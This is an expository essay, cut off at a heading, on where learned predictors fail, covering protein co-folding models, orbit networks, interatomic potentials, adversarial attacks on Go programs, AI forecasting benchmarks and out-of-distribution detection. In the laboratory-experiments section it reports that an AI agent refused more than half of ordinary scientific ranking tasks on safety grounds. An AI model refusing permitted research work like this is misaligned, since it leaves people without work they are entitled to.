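Many drugs work by settling into a pocket in a protein. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and the amino acids around the pocket determine which molecules it will hold. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, presented a learned model that predicts the position of every atom in a protein and a molecule bound to it. The user enters the sequence of amino acids and the molecule's chemical structure, and the program looks up related proteins for clues. It then places the atoms at random and moves them in many small steps towards a realistic arrangement, as it learned to do from structures measured in laboratories.

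Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, cite a benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 percent of molecules within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true position, compared with 38 percent for the previous best method. They tested whether the predictions of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, depend on the forces that hold a molecule in place. They used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in CDK2's binding pocket hold the negatively charged ATP in place.

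The team changed all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways. Replacing them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, removed nearly everything ATP binds to. Replacing them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, filled the pocket. The third version replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. All four models still placed ATP in the glycine pocket. Two of them also left it entirely inside the phenylalanine-filled pocket, and several predictions contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

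Masters and colleagues simulated the forces between the atoms to find out what should have happened. ATP stayed in the normal pocket 61 percent of the time, in the glycine pocket 42 percent of the time, and in the other two pockets not at all. Because ATP often stays in the glycine pocket, the models' result there is weak evidence against them. Their results for the other two pockets are much stronger evidence.

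Changing the molecule instead of the pocket gave mixed results. In simulations, glucose stayed in the protein it normally binds 91 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent with one methyl group attached and 6 percent with two. Boltz-1 wrongly kept glucose close to its original site even with methyl groups attached everywhere possible. Chai-1 moved it away after the first methyl group, when it should usually have stayed.

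Masters and colleagues also altered the pockets of 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among predictions with high confidence scores, 78 percent placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position before the changes, and 42 to 52 percent still placed it that close to the original position afterwards. Without simulations of these complexes, nobody knows how many of the molecules would really have detached. The errors probably occur because AlphaFold 3 looks up related proteins. A protein with a few altered amino acids still has the same relatives, so the network receives almost the same information as before.

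### Newer protein models

Newer models do better on unfamiliar pockets. The benchmark *Runs N' Poses* groups real protein–ligand complexes by their similarity to the training data, and *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the tested models' accuracy depended strongly on that similarity. Isomorphic Labs, which helped develop AlphaFold 3, reports that its newer system, IsoDDE, is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least similar group. A good score on real complexes still doesn't show that a model would respond correctly to an altered pocket.

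Most evidence on altered pockets concerns Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes an outside study that found Boltz-2 insensitive to mutations in the binding site. The same review mentions a sign that Boltz-2 does more than memorise. A database used in its training had swapped one compound's measurements between two proteins, and Boltz-2's predictions did not repeat the error.

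Natural mutations are a fairer test than replacing a whole binding pocket. *BoltzOmics* compared Boltz-2's predictions with laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind. The correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.76 for normal proteins to 0.48 to 0.60 for mutants, but the best conventional docking program reached only about 0.40 on the mutants.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, measured how much probability Boltz-2 gives to shapes that it rarely produces. Finding a shape of probability p by running the model repeatedly takes about 1/p runs, so Hasyim instead kept the early steps of a run, changed the random numbers in the later ones, and steered the search towards rare shapes while correcting for the steering. For chignolin, a tiny protein of ten amino acids, Boltz-2 gave a 0.0025 percent chance of leaving the folded shape, whereas experiments put the chance of finding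 it unfolded at about 45 percent. A user who treated Boltz-2's figures as probabilities would wrongly expect chignolin to be almost always folded.

Hasyim also found that Boltz-2 had learned some real physics. When a second drug took the first drug's place, Boltz-2 moved the first to a different pocket, matching laboratory measurements. A separate calculation of the forces roughly reproduced the energy barrier to leaving that pocket. But both arrangements were in the training data. Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 combines learned physics with memorisation and tends to predict shapes close to those in its training data.

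### Planets without gravity

A planet's path is much simpler than a protein's shape, and a single law explains it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network learned to predict the next positions of the planets and their sun from a series of earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

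The team then trained the network a little further, to output the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A network that had learned the law should need few examples to do this. Instead, its estimates for our own solar system were poor, even though the team had given it the true force at 1 percent of the points. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its estimates. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. A model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to Newton's law every time.

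That comparison is slightly unfair, because a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same orbit, so a planet's path contains almost no information about its mass. The missing masses may explain some of the errors, but they do not easily explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the network could have calculated from the positions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up. The network then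 predicted well, but when given 100 past positions, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, much as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton.

Gravity appeared when they showed the network only the last two positions. If r is now the planet's position measured from the sun, M the sun's mass and Δt a short time step, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM(Δt)² r(t)/|r(t)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. A network given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse, so it has to calculate the pull. Liu and colleagues could read the force from this network's internal values almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the network given 100 positions. This shows that the network calculates the force, but not that it would apply the law correctly to a new task.

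The network that fitted ellipses still made better long-range predictions, because using many positions averages out the noise. Training for accuracy therefore did not favor the law of gravity. Liu and colleagues suggest that only a network that has learned the mechanism could cope with a truly unfamiliar case, but they did not test this. One test would be to push a planet off course, so that an ellipse fitted to its old path would be wrong. An agent that wants to know the effect of its own push needs to predict the new path.

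### Atoms away from equilibrium

Engineers study materials for batteries and other products using learned models of the forces between atoms, which replace accurate but slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Such a model learns to predict the energy E of an arrangement of atoms, and the force on each atom is the rate at which E falls as that atom moves. The atoms in a stable material are arranged so that E is at a local minimum, and most of the training data come from arrangements near such minima.

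Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three widely applicable models, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on atoms displaced from their stable, low-energy arrangements. All three underestimated how steeply energy rises as atoms move away from those arrangements. For 1,000 compounds absent from the training data, the team simulated the atoms at 1,000 kelvin and compared the models' forces with quantum calculations. Each model's forces were too weak overall for more than 90 percent of the compounds.

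Such errors can greatly distort predictions of how fast atoms move through a crystal. A charged atom has to cross an energy barrier to move, and for 470 paths of magnesium through various crystals, the models mostly underestimated the barriers. The average error was 0.30 electronvolts for MACE-MP-0, the best of the three. The rate of crossing is roughly proportional to e^(−B/kT), where B is the barrier, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so underestimating the barrier by 0.30 electronvolts makes the predicted rate about 100,000 times too high.

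The errors are easy to reduce because nearly all of them run in the same direction. If a model's forces are consistently 80 percent of the true ones, a single quantum calculation is enough to detect this, and dividing every force by 0.8 removes most of the error. Deng and colleagues found that one extra data point corrected much of the weakness, as a light correction did for the European centre's forecasts of hurricane strength. They also recommended training future models on more high-energy arrangements, but their experiments, published in May 2024, do not show how much error would remain after such training.

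### Encircled at Go

Go programs have no missing data in the usual sense, because they are given all the rules and can generate any number of games. KataGo, the strongest freely available program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

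When KataGo examines about 4,000 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at that setting. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by placing a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounding and capturing the ring of stones that KataGo has formed. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of games.

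A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 percent of games. He also won after giving it nine extra stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary, but further training made the adversary effective again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one, they trained a defender and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they built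 a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' result for the undefended KataGo.

| Program attacked | Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
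| KataGo variant | Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and some adversaries did poorly when the defender searched more. One adversary won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. But each defender handled the rings it had trained on better than slightly different ones, which human players find no harder. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 version that involves no ring. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself has little reason to explore such positions. Training against a larger and more varied set of attacks might still produce a secure program. The newest version they tested dates from May 2024.

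### Comparing the failures

These predictors all learned from a narrow range of cases, mostly stable proteins and materials, undisturbed orbits, and games between sensible players. Within that range, a shortcut could score as well as the true mechanism, or better. The knowledge needed to avoid the errors already existed in force laws, quantum mechanics and the rules of Go. By the missing-knowledge test, the errors are therefore failures of reasoning, and poor evidence that a more capable predictor would fail too. Such a predictor could run the simulation that Masters and colleagues ran, provided it had reason to doubt its first answer.

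Some of these errors are easier to correct than others. The errors in atomic forces were consistent enough for one calculation to reduce them, while the orbit network needed a different design. Go programs trained repeatedly against known attacks remained vulnerable to new ones, even though the developers knew what kind of mistake to look for.

These failures also differ in how often they would matter. Materials scientists work with surfaces, defects and moving atoms every day, so they encounter the errors in atomic forces in normal use. A pocket is unlikely to have all its amino acids replaced at once in nature, though single mutations are common. KataGo's weakness appeared only because an adversary searched for it. People had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. The Go results therefore show that a superhuman system has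 gaps, but they are little evidence of how often it would run into them by chance. A rival would search for such gaps on purpose. An agent could also find them by accident if it compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, because a plan can rank first due to the predictor's error.

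## AI forecasts of world events and untried experiments

Elections, wars and prices don't follow known laws as orbits do, or fixed rules as Go does, so the only way to check a forecaster's skill is to record its forecasts and wait for the outcomes. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began recording political experts' forecasts and found that they did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of people who did much better. He called them superforecasters, and they are now the usual human standard for AI forecasters.

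### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster's Brier score, the measure from the heat records of 2022, is the average squared error over all the questions, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives five events an 80 percent chance each, and four of them happen. Her score is

(4 × (0.8 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)²)/5 = (0.16 + 0.64)/5 = 0.16.

If she had claimed to be certain of all five, she would have scored 0.20, and if she had answered 50 percent every time, 0.25. The score rewards her for stating her real uncertainty. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute, converts the Brier score B into an index, 100 × (1 − √B). On this index, she would get 60, a forecaster who always answered 50 percent would get 50, and one with perfect foresight would get 100.

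A fair test needs questions about the future, because a language model may have read the answers to older ones. Telling it to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of work by the forecasting website Metaculus and others, cites a test in which such instructions left a 52 percent gap in Brier scores. The review also notes that several claims of AI matching superforecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known, and that one of these results failed on a new set of questions. Some studies compare models with prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a probability. A market's final price reflects news that the model never saw, so *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used the price on the date when each model's training data ended.

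### Standings in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives ForecastBench scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that many systems probably beat superforecasters on questions generated from data series, such as share prices. One system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events.

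The human scores, however, come from forecasts that superforecasters made once, in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare these scores with those of AI systems that answered different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that these people worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and revise them.

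Metaculus makes a fairer comparison by giving people and AI bots the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that on 20 August a bot led the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

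### Dependence on markets and news

Some of this skill comes from information other people have gathered. On ForecastBench's questions from prediction platforms, every forecaster in the main contest sees the crowd's probability from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that someone who copied this number would score 70.9 on those questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with scores of about 76.6 and 75.6.

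ForecastBench also tested its own simple models, which get no news, with and without the market's forecast. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50 percent. The Metaculus bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, so their results are better evidence of independent skill, but the leading bots search the news intensively. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a system whose Brier score became 3.6 times worse in live forecasting when it lost access to web search. An agent considering an action that nobody else has thought of will find no market price for its consequences, and probably no news about them.

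### Which questions are harder

In the spring Metaculus tournament, the bots did better overall than the professionals on the 21 questions that asked for a number, but worse on the 63 yes-or-no questions and the nine multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are too small for firm conclusions. The professionals were more accurate on 64 percent of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

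All of these questions concerned events within about four months. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives two reasons why skill at that range might not carry over to distant events. Forecasters get little practice with questions that take years to resolve, and assuming that things will change slowly works well over a few months but may mislead them over decades. Metaculus builds this assumption into its test bots by instructing them to put extra weight on the status quo.

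Forecasts of AI progress show how the assumption can fail. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that an AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, an AI system settled one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The forecasters did foresee the possibility, since a 5 percent chance is high enough for a careful agent to prepare for, and one surprise of this size proves little. But Alexander adds that they have underestimated AI progress every year.

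An agent choosing an action needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if it acts and if it does not. About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

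Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show the effect of an action. If a weak economy makes voters turn to the opposition, an opposition victory predicts a weak economy without causing it. Each election happens only once, so nobody can observe what the other result would have led to. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position with one choice changed.

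### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known evidence that rich data may not be enough comes from predictions about individual lives. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables about 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers showed the researchers the outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes had been withheld.

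The measure was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared errors from always predicting the average),

so a perfect prediction scores 1 and the average scores 0. The best of 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. It used the mother's race, education and marital status, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth.

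To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They describe two kinds of error. The first arises because there are too few families to learn a pattern. The second, which no method could remove using the same data, arises when the survey missed something important or when something important happened after the survey. By the missing-knowledge test, a more capable predictor would have needed new measurements to avoid some errors of the second kind, and could not have avoided others if it made its prediction when the child was nine.

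Better data help with some outcomes. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the type used in language models on detailed Danish records of people's health, work and income. It predicted early deaths better than previous methods did, but the challenge covered different outcomes, so the two results are hard to compare.

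### Economics experiments before their results

Experiments are easier to predict than individual lives in one respect, because they usually report an average over many people, so individual accidents partly cancel out. Economists often register a public plan before running an experiment. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave such plans to six language models without web access and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended.

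The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Most of the true effects were small, so a forecast of zero would often have been close. But after Vivalt subtracted the random error in the experiments, Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for always forecasting zero and 0.0323 for forecasting the average effect in the other papers.

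Forecasts for a few papers accounted for much of the models' total error. The models gave wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict, so the width of a range gave some indication of the likely error. Vivalt notes that experiments with detailed public plans may be the easiest to forecast, and the models tended to be more accurate when the plan was longer.

### Laboratory experiments

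AI systems do much less well at predicting laboratory results. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave AI agents 116 tasks in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. In each task the agent had to rank a set of experiments by their measured result, such as the yield of a reaction, and it had eight hours, a computer and access to the web. For n experiments without ties, the score is

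1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank)/(n(n² − 1)).

If the true order of five experiments is A, B, C, D, E and the agent answers B, D, A, C, E, the ranks differ by 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0. The squares add up to 10, so the score is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5, compared with an average of 0 for random answers.

On 100 tasks from recent papers, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 0.478, although it refused more than half the tasks on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431. These tasks were harder than typical experiments, because the team chose many of them partly because they were hard for Astra. The other 16 tasks came from unpublished experiments, and model scores played no part in choosing them. On those, the eleven agents that completed enough of the tasks averaged between 0.206 and 0.405.

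Astra did no better at its highest effort setting than at medium effort, though it typically took 4.8 times as long. Tu and colleagues blame poor scientific judgement, since agents often calculated a quantity that was easy to compute but did not determine the result. The agents also tended to assume simple trends, such as that more of some property is always better. Their rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), much as the teams' predictions did in the Fragile Families Challenge. Several AI systems may therefore agree about an untried experiment only because they share an assumption.

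### Unfamiliar experiments

How well a model can foresee the results of new actions depends on whether its accuracy falls as experiments become less like past work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) provides the most direct comparison. A language model trained on past results read descriptions of two research ideas and predicted which would work better. It was right for 77 percent of the published pairs but only 63.6 percent of the unpublished ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. This suggests that novelty reduces accuracy but leaves it above chance. However, the unpublished set contained only 35 ideas, and published ideas differ in other ways, since researchers are more likely to publish ideas that worked.

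The agents can also be bad at predicting some properties of familiar materials. In one of Tu and colleagues' unpublished series, every agent ranked battery electrolytes by conductivity almost perfectly, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. When the agents ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages each could withstand, they scored between −0.55 and 0.07, no better than guessing. An agent could therefore correctly choose an electrolyte for its conductivity without being able to predict whether it would break down in use.

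### Questions nobody asks

A tournament can only score outcomes that somebody has thought to ask about, and even in the laboratory tasks, a scientist had already decided what to measure. A forecaster therefore loses no points for an unknown unknown unless it affects the answer to some other question, as it sometimes does. For example, if a tournament had included a question about how many cobras there would be a year after the bounty in colonial India, the governor would have scored badly even if nobody in the tournament had thought of snake breeding. But the question would not have measured harm to anything else.

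Even when a question covers a rare disaster, the Brier score hardly rewards foresight. If an event has probability q, a forecaster who answers zero has an expected score only q² worse than one who correctly answers q. For a 1 percent chance, the difference is 0.0001, compared with a gap of roughly 0.04 between superforecasters and ordinary people on ForecastBench. Even if the disaster happens, the forecaster who answered zero scores only 0.02 worse on that question than one who answered 1 percent (1 against 0.98). Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalises a near-zero forecast much more heavily, but only if the event occurs.

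An AI forecaster could also write its own list of possible outcomes. De Neufville points out that decision-makers need to explore many alternatives and that hiring human forecasters to do this is often too slow and expensive. AI systems could produce far longer lists, but nobody can be sure that a list is complete, and people may notice an omission only when the missing outcome happens.

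## Whether a learned predictor can tell when not to be trusted

A predictor that has left an outcome off its list might still detect that a situation is unfamiliar. It would then assign a high ξ, Halpern and colleagues' symbol for the chance of something its models cannot explain, to the actions most likely to have unforeseen results. An agent with such a predictor could stop or ask for help when it could no longer predict reliably. To estimate this kind of uncertainty in a learned predictor, engineers compare several trained networks, score how familiar an input is, measure errors on past cases, or ask the model how sure it is.

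### Disagreement within an ensemble

A developer can train several networks on the same data from different random starting values and give them all the same input. Suppose two of them estimate the chance of rain. If both give 50 percent, they agree that it is a toss-up. If one gives 90 percent and the other 10, the average is also 50 percent, but each network is fairly sure and they contradict each other. Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals 1 for a fair coin, separates the two cases:

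entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the forecasts + disagreement.

Suppose two networks forecast the same yes-or-no event. If both give it a 50 percent chance, their averaged forecast has 1 bit of entropy, all of it from the uncertainty within each network's forecast. If one gives 90 percent and the other 10 percent, the averaged forecast still has 1 bit of entropy, but about 0.47 bits come from the uncertainty within each forecast and 0.53 bits from the disagreement between them. Engineers usually treat the disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

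Networks trained on the same data have the same gaps, so they can agree and still be wrong. For example, the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones all wrongly forecast that Hurricane Lee would weaken at first. Using different designs helps only partly. In Tu and colleagues' laboratory tasks, AI agents from different companies agreed more with one another than with the measurements.

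Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that more data can even make disagreement less useful. With unlimited familiar data, only one setting of a network's parameters still fits, so disagreement disappears even on inputs unlike any in the data. They trained a classifier to sort images into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and tracked the range of parameter settings that the data allowed. As the number of training images grew, the range narrowed and the classifier got worse at detecting images of anything else.

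### Scores for familiarity

A more direct approach is to train a density model, which learns how probable each possible input is under the training data, and to distrust any forecast whose input the model rates as improbable. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that such a model can rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable than familiar ones. They trained a density model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on new photographs of the same kind and on pictures of house numbers. The new photographs scored 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a more probable input. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, and the model rated a typical house number as roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times as probable as a typical photograph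 of the kind it had trained on.

Two other types of density model made the same mistake. A model trained on house numbers, however, correctly rated the photographs as less probable. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to how much pixel values vary in each set of images.

An input can be highly probable by this measure and still be completely unlike the data. Suppose each training example is a list of 1,000 numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of a list is proportional to e^(−S/2), where S is the sum of the squared numbers. In the training data, S is nearly always close to 1,000. A list of 1,000 zeros has S = 0, so its density is roughly e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical training example, yet nothing like it will turn up in the data.

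Later density models might avoid that error, but Li and colleagues argue that density is the wrong quantity. To decide whether an input is foreign, a detector has to compare its probability among foreign inputs with its probability among familiar ones, and a density model learns only the probability among familiar ones. Improving a density model can therefore make it worse at detecting foreign inputs. When Li and colleagues degraded a density model of image features, its detection of foreign images steadily improved.

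### Classifiers that meet something new

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs rely on a classifier's confidence. Li and colleagues object that a network trained to tell cats from dogs has learned only what separates those two animals. If an aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats, the network may confidently label it a dog. They tested 14 image classifiers, setting the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images also passed.

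Training a network on some examples that belong to none of its classes helps it recognise other such examples only if they are similar. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then correctly classified bottles and cans as "something else", but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines.

Detection improves slowly as networks get larger. To find the best that any detector could do with a network's features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, although a real detector would not have the foreign ones. Even with features from the largest network, which was trained on images from across the internet, the classifier ranked a foreign image as more familiar than a familiar one in over 5 percent of pairs on a hard test. This criticism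 applies mainly to predictors with narrow training. A model trained on aeroplanes as well as pets can distinguish an aeroplane from a cat or a dog, so broader training removes some of these errors. It can't remove an error about something that is absent from the training data but resembles something in it.

### When detection cannot be learned

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when a program can learn to detect foreign inputs from familiar examples alone. They count detection as learnable if, given enough examples, the program gets close to the best available rule whatever the foreign inputs are.

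A learned predictor cannot tell when not to be trusted if unfamiliar inputs can look the same as familiar ones. Suppose a wildlife camera's program was trained only on pictures of deer, and a new species arrives that looks just like a deer in the pictures. The best rule is to accept such pictures as deer if the new species is rare and to reject them if it is common. The training pictures are the same in both cases, so the program will choose the same rule in both and be wrong in one. As in Young's coin-flip example, more data from the same source would not help.

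Detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and foreign inputs never look alike. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, which may contain foreign inputs or inputs of the familiar kind that have not come up yet. Fang and colleagues prove that, in this setting, standard neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also find conditions that make detection easier to learn, such as when foreign images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

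Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that detectors work reasonably well in practice and that the theory is too pessimistic. The standard definition of learnability requires the same number of examples to be enough in every case. If the number may vary from case to case, several of the impossibility results become positive ones. Detection is then possible in principle, but a user who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell whether the program has had enough examples.

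Inputs that look alike are the bigger problem for an agent about to act. An action can match past actions in everything the agent has recorded but differ in something it has never measured, as with the hidden pocket in the pinball machine.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a range around each forecast, with a guarantee about how often the truth will fall inside. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version. A forecaster measures the size of a trained model's error on each of n past cases that it did not train on. For a 90 percent guarantee, she orders the errors from smallest to largest and picks the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. She then adds this error to each new forecast and subtracts it to get the two ends of the range. With 99 past cases, she uses the 90th smallest error. If that error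 is 4 °C and the model forecasts 20 °C, the range is 16 to 24 °C.

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the ranges will then be wide. It relies only on exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

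But the 90 percent is an average over all cases. A method that covered 95 percent of ordinary cases and none of the strangest 5 percent would still meet the target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the same coverage for each input.

The argument also breaks down when the data shift, because the new error no longer has an equal chance of every rank. If the model is worse on new cases than on any past one, every new error ranks last and the coverage is zero. Barber and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. Let dᵢ measure how much the probabilities of the whole data set change if the new case swaps places with past case i, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete one. The coverage falls short of its target by at most

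(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

With exchangeable data every dᵢ is 0 and the guarantee holds in full. If the new case comes from a completely different source, the limit is close to 1 and guarantees nothing.

When conditions drift slowly, giving recent cases more weight helps. On Australian electricity data, the ordinary method's coverage fell far below the 90 percent target for a long stretch, while Barber and colleagues' weighted version stayed close to it. A sudden change is harder to handle because at first there are no cases from after it.

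The loss can be large in practice. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease prediction models against a coverage target of 90 percent. Four of them met the target on patients from the original data set. On a different group of patients, coverage was only 21 to 25 percent for all five.

Detecting that data have shifted does not necessarily tell a system whether its predicted ranges are still reliable. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fell within the predicted ranges, dropped by 77.1 percentage points on one task and by only 0.1 on another. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal had almost no relation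 to the loss of coverage. An agent that stopped trusting its ranges whenever these tests detected a shift would have discarded good forecasts as well as bad ones.

Lee found that a model's reliance on a single input was a better warning sign. Across 16 tasks, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.85 with lost coverage. But it worked for only some types of model, and much less well for neural networks.

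### Confidence and abstention in language models

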